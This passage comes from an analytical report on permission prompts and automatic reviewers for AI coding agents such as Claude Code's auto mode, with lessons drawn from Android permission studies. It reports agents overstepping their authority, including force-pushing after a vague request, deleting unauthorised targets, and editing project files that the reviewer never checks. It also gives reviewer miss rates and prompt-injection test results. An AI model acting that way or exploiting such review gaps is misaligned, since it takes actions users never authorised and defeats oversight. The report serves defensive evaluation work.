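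A deny rule can easily enforce an instruction such as "do not run `rails credentials`" by blocking that command. "Never commit secrets" is harder to enforce because Claude Code's permission rules match commands and file paths and can't inspect a file's contents. They also can't express "run `npm publish` only when cutting a release", since the harness would have to detect whether a release was under way. Yan's search missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of complete files, and the projects were mostly small and recent, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the examples show why approval classes wouldn't solve this problem either, since what the developer wants to forbid often depends on the content or the occasion.

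Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure counts someone who once saved an approval for `npm test` together with someone who never sees a prompt. The 25% figure is more informative, but it doesn't distinguish developers working in a disposable virtual machine, where bypassing the checks is reasonable, from those working on a laptop full of company files.

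When Claude Code's automatic reviewer is on, it suspends the allow rules that it recognises as permitting arbitrary code, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review. The rules return when the user switches to another mode. Users can therefore avoid the effects of an over-broad allow list without editing it, but Anthropic acknowledges that its own list of rules to suspend can't be complete.

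### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. Anthropic concludes that many people approve by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish it, because most prompts should be approved anyway.

Let *d* be the share of prompts that concern a harmful call, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of harmless calls that the reviewer refuses anyway. Then:

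**Refusal rate = (*d* × *c*) + ((1 − *d*) × *r*)**

The left side is 3% in Anthropic's records. The records don't include any of the three quantities on the right, and very different combinations of them produce the same total. The reviewers in this table are invented, and each sees 1,000 prompts.

| Reviewer | Harmful calls | Harmful calls refused | Harmless calls refused | Approval rate | False-negative rate |
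|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 | 29 | 1 | 97% | 3% |
| Careless | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% | 97% |
| Careful, with a safer agent | 5 | 5 | 25 | 97% | 0% |

All three reviewers look the same in the usage records. The first reads every prompt and misses one harmful call. The second refuses about one prompt in 33, roughly at random, and lets through 29 harmful calls. The third catches every harmful call but also refuses 25 harmless ones, perhaps because the agent was about to do something pointless.

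At a refusal rate of 3%, a developer who sees 100 prompts in a day would still refuse three of them. If fewer than 3% of calls are harmful, a reviewer who refused every harmful call and no others would approve more than 97%.

A reviewer can approve nearly everything for reasons other than fatigue, since automatic reviewers, which don't get tired, also have high approval rates. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration of Codex at OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's similar reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. These systems see different actions from Claude Code's users, so their rates aren't a standard for people to meet.

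Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of single requests. This contrast is Anthropic's better evidence that users approve requests carelessly, because it shows that the same population is willing to say no. But people often reject plans for reasons other than safety. A developer may reject a safe plan because it takes the wrong approach or because they have thought of something to add, whereas a request to run the tests offers little to disagree with. The gap would be evidence of carelessness only if bad requests were about as common as bad plans, and nobody has measured that.

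The contrast does support asking people to approve larger units of work, such as plans. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns the developer's own goal, so the developer is well placed to judge it. Approving a plan can't replace checks on individual calls, though, because the agent may depart from it.

Some people may also be supervising in ways that the approval rate doesn't measure. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users let the agent work without individual approvals more often than other users did, but also interrupted it more often. A developer who watches the work and stops it when something looks odd could be supervising quite well without any prompts. But interrupting comes too late for an action that does its damage in a second, such as deleting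 a database.

Usage records don't label which calls were harmful, so researchers can't use them alone to tell careful reviewers from careless ones. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic knew which call was harmful because it had planted the dangerous command.

### Comparing sessions that went wrong

Anthropic also compared the harm in real sessions under manual approval and under its automatic reviewer. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model then scored each session from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action and, separately, on how severe the harm was. The severity scale ran from a reversible change to a scratch file up to irreversible damage to a whole company.

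Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Severity 7 corresponds to something like deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The second scale is a strength, because without it the comparison would count drastic actions that the user had wanted. But these are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 20 contained serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Automatic sessions tend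 to run longer and contain more actions, so they could plausibly trigger more false alarms. Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers needed to check this.

The two groups may also have been doing different work. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends reviewing actions by hand for high-stakes changes to production systems. If developers followed that advice, manual sessions had more opportunities to damage a live database.

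A harmful action in a manual session may have run without a person's approval. Manual mode follows the user's saved rules, including the ones that allow any Python script, while the automatic reviewer ignores those rules. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the harmful actions reached a prompt, so some of the difference between 6.3% and 2.4% may come from broad allow lists rather than the quality of anyone's review.

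## How accurately tools and actions can be classified

A harness can classify an agent's actions at two points. It can label a tool once, when the user connects it, using the tool's name and description. It can also judge each call just before it runs, using the call's inputs and the user's request. Labelling `delete_branch` only requires recognising that the tool deletes things. Judging a call to it is much harder, because the harness has to decide whether this user wanted this branch deleted.

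Either method can make two kinds of error. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Both rates are needed to judge a check, because one that blocks everything has no false negatives and one that blocks nothing has no false positives.

### Labelling tools from their descriptions

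Yan tested labelling on 120 of the 538 tools in the study's collection, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled what each tool does (read, create, modify, delete, send, spend, run code and so on), whether it handles sensitive data such as health or bank records, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. A tool could have several action labels.

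The three people agreed closely, scoring 0.88 for actions and 0.89 for the other two questions on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they saw only each tool's name, description and list of inputs, so they were agreeing about what the tool appears to do.

Yan then gave the same information to a language model, Claude Sonnet 5. After using 20 of the tools to refine the instructions, Yan tested the model on the other 100. Its full set of action labels matched the people's for 69% of these tools, and its main action label matched for 90%.

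Suppose a tool cancels a meeting and emails the guests. People label it "delete" and "send", with "delete" as the main action. A model that answers only "delete" gets the main action right but fails exact-set agreement because it misses "send". If a user allows deletions but forbids sending, that omission would let the emails go out. Exact-set agreement can also be too strict, because an extra "read" label counts as a failure even though it would rarely change a decision.

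Yan compared the model with three simpler methods on all 120 tools. The comparison slightly favours the model, since the 120 include the tools used to refine its instructions.

| Method | How it labels a tool | Exact set | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Interprets the name, description and inputs | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keyword matching | Looks for words such as "delete" | 43.3% | 78.3% |
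| Broad scopes | Chooses read, write or admin, then assigns every action in that group | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Text similarity | Copies the labels of the tool with the most similar text | 43.3% | 45.8% |

Broad scopes predict a tool's main action almost as well as keywords do, but they predict its exact set of actions badly because each scope covers several. Text similarity probably works poorly because a tool that creates something and a tool that deletes it have very similar descriptions.

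Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. With the model's labels, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of the tools they should have allowed. When the model's low-confidence answers went to the user instead, the share of tools that should have been stopped but could pass without review fell to 11%, while unnecessary interventions rose to 7%. The model's confidence fell below the threshold for this safeguard on only three of the 120 tools.

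The model's answers also varied between runs. Yan had it label ten difficult tools and ten clear ones ten times each. Each clear tool got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones got different action labels. A harness can hide this by storing the first answer, but then the permission rule for a difficult tool depends partly on chance.

Yan concludes that this labelling isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. That seems right, even though the tools were harder to label than average, because Yan didn't test deliberately misleading descriptions. Even an honest description can omit an effect, and nobody can label that effect correctly from the description alone. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) therefore advises developers to disclose any changes a tool makes and any data it sends elsewhere, and advises clients to check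 tools before offering them to an agent.

### Whether tool authors' hints are right

A tool's author knows the code, so the author's read-only and destructive hints could be more accurate than labels inferred from the tool's description, but many authors don't provide any. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the hints on 98,291 tools from the remote servers they could reach in the official MCP registry and found that 26% of the tools had none. That share rises to 47% without one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools and fills in every hint on all of them.

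The destructive hint appears on 66% of the tools, but mostly on tools also marked read-only, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of the tools have a destructive hint that applies, and 3.1% are marked as destructive. Trofimov and Novikov didn't check whether the hints were true.

The closest measurement of accuracy is in *When Neither Side Confirms*, by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026). They used a program to search 1,000 code repositories from the registry for tools that might be destructive. Two language models from different companies then read the code of 366 of these tools, and a third settled disagreements. The models classed 269 as destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two people checked a sample of 60 and agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five, the models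 had called a reversible or harmless action destructive.

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every harness asked for approval unless a tool's hints declared it safe. In 5.4% of pairings of a destructive tool with a harness, the call would still run without approval because the tool's author had marked it read-only or non-destructive. Including the destructive tools that the search program missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%. So perhaps one destructive tool in ten is wrongly marked as safe.

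Missing hints are much more common. An estimated 70% of destructive tools (95% interval 43% to 88%) have neither a destructive hint nor a built-in confirmation step. A missing hint does no harm if the client treats the tool as destructive, as it should under the protocol. But in 39 of the 41 open-source harnesses and toolkits that Yao and colleagues examined, a destructive hint did not affect whether an ordinary call ran.

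Assuming the worst would also cause many more prompts. Among tools that the program had flagged but the models judged harmless, applications would ask the user in 83% of pairings, up from 33%. The program had flagged most of these tools because they looked dangerous, so the rate for harmless tools in general may differ.

The search program tests how well simple rules can classify tools. It looked for verbs such as "delete" and "send" in tool names, as well as destructive hints, warnings in descriptions and confirmation code. In 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues listed in full, the program found 188 destructive tools but flagged only 54 of them as possibly destructive, missing 71%. This is a good reason to use names to recognise a few safe tools, as OpenClaw does, rather than to look for dangerous ones.

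### How Claude Code judges each call

Claude Code's automatic reviewer is part of a permission mode called auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan start in auto mode by default from version 2.1.283.

Auto mode sorts calls into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers built-in tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and calls that match the user's own narrow allow rules. These run at once.
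- **Tier 2** covers edits to files inside the project. These also run at once, because the user can review them through version control.
- **Tier 3** covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools, sub-agents and changes to files outside the project. A model judges each of these calls.

The tiers are effectively approval classes, and auto mode uses the model only where a class would be too coarse. It ignores broad allow rules such as "allow Python" because they would put almost any action in Tier 1. A rule that allows only a code formatter still applies.

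Auto mode hides the agent's explanations from the reviewing model. It also hides the output of earlier calls, because that output might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic found that the model was worse at catching overreach when it was also given the explanations and outputs. It caught the most overreach when given only the calls, without the user's messages, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

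Because of this choice, if the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never named that job, the model can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since added some context about the environment. For example, the model now receives the state of the repository before a `git` command that could discard unsaved work, and auto mode checks whether the destination is public before code leaves the machine.

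The model judges each call in up to two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning, and is told to err towards blocking. Most calls pass and run. If the first stage flags a call, the model looks at the same information again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. It checks the call against more than twenty rules about what to block, then a list of exceptions, then what the user authorised. It is told to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

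### What auto mode's error rates mean

Anthropic published error rates for three sets of calls in March 2026.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

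The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepts the extra misses because a reviewer that wrongly blocked one call in 12 would disrupt long tasks.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary work, but it comes from about nine missed calls in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

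When dangerous calls are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 calls, a reviewer with Anthropic's error rates would block 83 of the 100 dangerous calls and about 400 harmless ones, so more than four in five blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes are tolerable mainly because a blocked agent can try another approach without interrupting the user.

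In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes. The model treated this as permission to force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried changing the model's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

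In further results that Anthropic published in August 2026, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted in 1,053 test sessions. These commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, so they don't test the ambiguous cases that caused most of the earlier misses.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo also tested both versions on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement wasn't just a matter of memorising Apollo's examples.

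Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, tried prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so the test is very weak evidence of how well the reviewer works. It is better evidence for the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, although those settings may differ in other ways. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

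### Requests that leave the target unclear

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using requests whose scope was deliberately ambiguous. Their test set, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each simulated system contained targets the user had authorised and similar ones the agent had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" when the system also held other jobs with similar names.

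The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many targets they might cover and whether the system was in production. Fixed rules determined which targets each request authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in auto mode and attempted 253 changes. Claude Opus judged whether each change stayed within the authorised targets. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

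| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Reviewed by the model | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits inside the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The middle row is the most worrying. The model blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 32% of the safe ones, so a block didn't indicate that an action was unsafe. The agent retried some blocked commands one at a time, which inflated the count of safe actions blocked. The model was stricter on production systems but not more accurate. Across all actions there, auto mode blocked 25% of the unsafe ones and 35% of the safe ones.

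The bottom row follows from Tier 2. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited a project file that recorded the state of the system, and the model never reviews such edits. These edits accounted for 49 of the 78 misses in the task of deleting stored files. In many real projects, editing such a record wouldn't delete anything from the storage service, so the finding matters most for projects where files such as server configurations control live systems.

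Auto mode made little difference to the final results. The agent safely completed about 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 without any permission checks.

Ji and colleagues point out that these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases near the limit of what the user had allowed. They also ran each request only once, in April 2026, with one agent model and simulated commands. Anthropic's later changes may have helped, particularly with code branches, since the reviewer now sees more of the repository's state. Ordinary users would rarely make so many ambiguous requests, but an administrator of shared systems might.

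### The same command with different effects

A clear request doesn't help if the reviewer can't tell what a command will do, as with `npm test`. To measure this problem, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the YoloFS projects to 102 dangerous tasks in which ordinary commands have hidden destructive effects. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command, but the command runs harmless code, so a reviewer that only reads the command can't distinguish the two.

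Their own system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. It saves the state of a sandbox that has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records what happens.
3. It produces a short report of the files changed, the connections attempted and the output.
4. A separate model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

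| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode, with a different reviewing model | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, Caper's model prevented much of the harm only by treating everything as suspicious, so it also blocked most of the safe twins. Asking it to predict the effects prevented more harm but made it no more selective. Observing the effects gave it the information it needed to tell the twins apart.

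Wu and colleagues tested auto mode's rules and procedure with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so auto mode's figure doesn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. The comparison with Caper is still informative because both used the same reviewing model. Replacing auto mode's reviewer with Caper inside Claude Code reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

The test also included YoloFS, which relies on the agent to undo mistakes, and harm remained in 35.3% of the 102 dangerous tasks. The agent undid something in only 66 of them, although it had corrected most of the damage in a smaller test by Zhong and colleagues. This suggests that an independent reviewer should see the effects too.

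These tasks were designed around hidden effects, so they favor Caper. On SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks with more varied dangers, harm fell from 19.7% without a reviewer to 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Caper can restore files after running `npm test`, but it can't undo anything that happens outside its sandbox, such as sending an email.

### The same operation with different permission

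In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) reversed the test by keeping the operation fixed and changing whether the user had authority for it. For example, an agent may issue a refund when someone has delegated that power to it, but not after that person has withdrawn it.

Researchers wrote 50 scenarios, each with two permitted and two forbidden versions. Three security experts labelled the 200 versions and initially agreed on 186. A reviewer that approves everything, or rejects everything, gets half of them right.

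Jing and colleagues tested eight reviewing set-ups on 160 of the versions. The two that made no mistakes were Qwen3.5-27B, a general model that reasoned before answering, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, a model built to apply written policies. Qwen3Guard approved 72 of the 80 forbidden requests because it screens for harmful content, which a refund does not contain.

They then gave three models 1,215 requests from public examples of formal access rules, for which software can compute the right answer.

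| Model | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Permitted requests not approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 | 179 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 111 |

Adding a second reviewer can do more harm than good. Requiring approval from both Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard eliminated the one wrong approval, but also 171 correct ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a wrong approval would do, and for most office work it wouldn't be worth it.

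A reviewer model can also make few wrong approvals because it often fails to give a usable answer. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation with its decision, it gave no usable answer for 117 to 124 of the 160 requests in repeated runs. The harness treats a missing answer as a refusal, so these failures looked like caution. A fixed output format solved that problem, but the model still wrongly approved some requests and wrongly refused others.

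These results are much better than auto mode's on AmPermBench, probably because each request came with the policy and a record of who had granted which permissions. In AmPermBench, the reviewer had a vague sentence from the user and often couldn't see who owned the target. Good models can apply written permissions accurately, but users rarely write them before asking an agent to clean something up.

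### Misjudged effects and misjudged consent

Errors in labelling tools are all errors about what the tools do, because a label doesn't take the user's wishes into account. They include the 14% of tools that Yan's "never" rules missed and the destructive tools whose authors declared them safe. Wu and colleagues' hidden deletions are also errors of this kind, because the user consented to the command only on the understanding that it did what its name suggested.

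Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, and all the errors in Jing and colleagues' test, were errors about whether the user had consented to the action. AmPermBench also found errors about an action's effect. Of its 115 missed actions, 51 were file edits that no model reviewed, because Tier 2 wrongly assumes that an edit inside the project can do little harm. The model did review the other 64, and the main difficulty was judging whether the user's request covered that particular branch, job, service or file.

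A harness can often reduce errors about what a call does without involving the user, by inspecting the code, running the command in a sandbox or checking which files changed. It can also reduce some errors about what the user consented to. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", the harness can look up who owns the job before the call runs. But if the user says "clean up the old branches" and hasn't decided whether that includes the shared ones, no record contains the answer, so even a more accurate classifier would need the user to decide.

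## What phone permissions and security warnings showed

The largest body of earlier evidence on how people answer permission requests comes from phones. Android, Google's phone operating system, sorted app permissions into classes long before AI agents existed, and millions of people have answered its requests. The phone studies below appeared between 2012 and 2021, and none involves an AI agent.

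### Android's levels and groups

Android's documentation describes four protection levels, which determine how an app gets a permission.

| Level | What it covers | How an app gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Low-risk abilities, such as changing the wallpaper | Automatically, at installation |
| Signature | Abilities reserved for apps signed with the same certificate as the app or system that defines the permission | Automatically, if the certificates match |
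| Dangerous | Private data and stronger control over the phone, such as contacts, location and the microphone | The user allows it in a prompt |
| Special | Particularly powerful abilities, such as drawing over other apps | The user switches it on in the settings |

Only dangerous permissions trigger an ordinary prompt. The special level is an interesting precedent for control-plane calls because a user in a hurry can't grant a special permission by clicking through a prompt.

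Android also puts related permissions into groups, such as one for sending and receiving text messages, so users see fewer prompts. Like an approval class, a group lets one decision cover several abilities.

Up to version 5.1, Android listed all of an app's permissions at installation, and the user had to accept them all or not install the app. Since version 6.0, released in 2015, apps have had to ask for dangerous permissions while running, often when they first need them. According to Android's account of the change, the user can now allow one group of permissions and refuse another.

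### Reading the list at installation

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the old system in *Android Permissions*. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps. The next month they met 25 people in a coffee shop and watched them install apps on their own phones, without mentioning security beforehand.

In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the observed installations, four of 24 people looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who knew about it said they used to read it but had stopped.

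The survey also tested whether people understood permission warnings. Each person saw three, drawn from a set of 11, and ticked what each would let an app do. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, eight (2.6%) got all three right.

That figure overstates how confused people were. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right choice and no wrong one, and someone with a 50% chance of getting each question right would get all three right only one time in eight. Respondents got 21% of the individual questions completely right, and 53% of their answers included at least one right choice.

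The installation page showed a broad category in large type and the specific permission below it in small type. Many people seem to have made mistakes because they relied on the category. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". Of the 83 people asked about it, 30 correctly said that it let an app place calls, but 27 thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card.

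The coffee-shop interviews showed the same problem. Participants explained the permissions of an app they already used and got 39% right on average. They described 29% of the permissions too broadly, nearly always because of the category heading. One person saw "Personal information" above the permission to read contacts and concluded that the app could get their passwords.

People also struggled to work out what an app could not do. Only nine of the 25 correctly said whether their chosen app could send text messages. To know that "full Internet access" didn't include texting, a user had to know that Android had a separate permission for texting, one of more than 100 at the time. One participant who had done some Android programming got this wrong too.

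Felt and colleagues recommended a list short enough to remember, more accurate category names, and warnings about risks instead of resources. The case for a short list supports having only a few approval classes, since a user could learn them all. But the classes also need accurate names, because "Mutating" is so broad that, as a heading, it could mislead people at least as badly as "Personal information" did.

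### Permissions people would have refused

Even someone who understands a permission may not expect an app to use it at a particular moment. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week. The phones recorded every permission use and occasionally took a screenshot when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. Participants then looked at the screenshots, learned what the app had accessed, and said whether they would have prevented the access.

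The 36 participants would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests, or 35%, and 30 participants would have blocked at least one. Under the system then in use, installing the app had already approved all of these requests. The most common reason for objecting was that the app didn't seem to need the data for what it was doing.

These answers were hypothetical, and refusing in a survey is easier than refusing when the app might stop working. People refused less in a later study of live prompts, *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017), in which 157 participants accepted 84% of requests over six weeks. Live decisions alone can't explain the gap, because the requests also differed. Many requests in the earlier study came from apps running in the background, and participants wanted to block 43% of these, compared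 with 29% of requests from apps they could see or otherwise tell were running.

Wijesekera and colleagues also checked whether one decision could substitute for later ones. When the survey asked a person twice about the same app and permission, the two answers matched only 51.3% of the time. Because people blocked 35% of requests overall, unrelated answers would match about 55% of the time, so the first answer seems not to have predicted the second. When the app's visibility was also the same both times, the answers matched 83.5% of the time.

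This is good evidence against standing rules that record only who is asking and for what. An agent's equivalent of visibility might be its current task or directory. OpenClaw captures some of that context by tying a saved command to one directory.

### Whether asking at first use helped

In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested how well people understood permission prompts after apps began asking at first use. They showed 359 Android and iPhone users four prompts each and asked what the app could do if the user agreed. Only 6.1% got all four completely right.

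This is higher than the 2.6% in the older survey, but comprehension was still poor. The two tests differed in their questions, scoring options and how they recruited people, so they can't show whether the new prompts helped.

Users understood some of Android's permission groups much better than others. About 80% fully understood the location group, but only 10% fully understood the phone group and 8% the contacts group. People usually knew the obvious ability a group granted and missed the others. For contacts, 90% knew that an app could read their contacts, but only 24% realised that it could also read their Google account's email address. More than three quarters didn't know that permission to "make and manage phone calls" also let an app read the phone's unique ID, which can be used for tracking.

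Shen and colleagues conclude that people understand larger permission groups less well. The correlation is strong (−0.885) but isn't statistically significant with so few group sizes (*p* = 0.114). Larger groups also tend to have more right answers, which makes a perfect score harder. The examples of hidden abilities are therefore better evidence than the correlation. They suggest that users judge a class by its most familiar member, which is a serious problem if "edit files" also includes editing the agent's permissions.

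The choices in a prompt can help users understand what they are approving. iPhone users could allow access to their location always or only while using the app, and 83% understood that "always" included access in the background. In an earlier study of prompts without this choice, as few as 17% of users knew that background apps could have the same abilities as visible ones. Claude Code lets users approve one command or all commands that begin the same way, which may likewise make the scope of an approval clearer.

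In a second survey, of 1,200 people, those who understood a permission were less likely to grant it in five of six comparisons, although only three of the differences were statistically significant. For example, 74% of Android users who understood the location permission would have given it to an energy company's app, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Understanding may have made people more careful, or careful people may have read the prompt more closely.

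Another risk is that users mistake the requester's explanation for the system's. On iPhones, the app's developer writes the reason shown in the prompt, but 47.5% of iPhone users in the first survey thought it came from the system. If a harness displays an agent's own description of a command, users could likewise take it for the harness's assessment.

### What repetition does

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they see repeatedly. To measure it, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, built an app store and had 102 students use it on their own phones for three weeks. Each weekday, the students downloaded and ranked three apps. They had strict instructions to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and they had to pass a quiz on these four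 permissions before starting.

The students saw about five permission warnings a day, roughly a third of which included a forbidden permission. One group's warnings always looked the same, while the other group's appeared with varying colours, symbols and animations.

| Warnings | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance | 87% | 55% |
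| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

With unchanging warnings, the share of risky apps that students accepted rose from 13% to 45%. The students knew which permissions to refuse, so ignorance can't explain the rise. Some may have grown bored or noticed that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule, but that applies to both groups. The 21-point difference between the groups at the end is therefore a better measure of habituation than the rise.

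A companion experiment used brain scans and eye tracking over five days and found that attention to warnings partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. Five warnings a day is very few for a coding agent, and testers also became less vigilant over long agent sessions. Changing a prompt's appearance might slow the decline, but it doesn't make an obscure command easier to understand.

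### Choosing how to ask

If attention is limited, one remedy is to save prompts for decisions that need them. Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask For Permission*, proposed choosing the way of asking separately for each permission, through five questions in a fixed order:

1. Can the user easily undo the action? If so, allow it automatically.
2. If an app abused the permission, would the result be merely annoying? If so, allow it automatically.
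3. Did the user start the action? If so, build the approval into a control that the operating system provides, such as a photo picker or a "send" button.
4. Can the user alter the action before it happens? If so, use a similar control, such as a screen for reviewing and editing new calendar events.
5. Does the action have to work when the user isn't there to approve it? If not, show a confirmation prompt. If it does, ask for approval at installation.

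Automatically granted permissions come with a record of which app did what, so the user can undo a change or remove the app. Photo pickers and "send" buttons demand less of the user's attention than a prompt because the user has to touch them anyway to finish the task.

Felt and colleagues applied the questions to 83 phone permissions. They would allow 55% automatically, build 23% into system controls, use prompts for 16% and ask for 6% at installation. They also checked 20 popular iPhone apps and found users would see an average of one prompt for every four apps. But they didn't test the design on users.

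These percentages count kinds of permission, not requests. In the 2015 field study, apps made about 213 requests per person per hour for the 12 permissions that the proposal reserved for prompts. Even a small class can produce an unmanageable number of prompts if the system asks every time. Asking only at first use, separately for visible and hidden apps, would have cut the prompts to an average of 34 per person over the week.

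The same questions give mostly sensible results for an agent.

| Agent's action | Deciding answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the invoice file | The user can undo it through version control | Run and record it |
| Email a customer | The user can alter it first | Show an editable draft with a "send" button |
| Restart a live server without being asked | None of the earlier questions settles it, and the user is present | Show a prompt |
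| Send invoices every night | It must work while the user is away | Ask in advance |
| Add `npm test` to the allow list | The user can easily undo it | Run and record it |

The last result is wrong because removing an entry from an allow list takes seconds but doesn't undo the commands that ran while it was there. A version for agents would have to identify control-plane calls before the first question.

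### From fixed permissions to new commands

A phone permission covers the same resource in every app. Android's developers can therefore write one description of the permission to read contacts, test whether people understand it, and improve it for everyone. Harness developers could do the same for a tool with a fixed operation, such as `delete_event`, so the phone studies apply most directly to read-only and mutating tools.

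They apply less well to exec-capable calls, because the agent may have written the command a moment earlier. A user can fully understand the "run a command" permission and still have no idea what a particular command will do. Neither better class names nor a carefully tested description of the shell tool can solve that.

An agent's prompt has an advantage over a phone's because it can show the exact command or the recipient of an email. Many users of coding agents are programmers, unlike most people in the phone studies. So the low comprehension scores aren't good estimates of how well developers understand the commands they review, although the effects of repetition and misleading labels are more likely to carry over.

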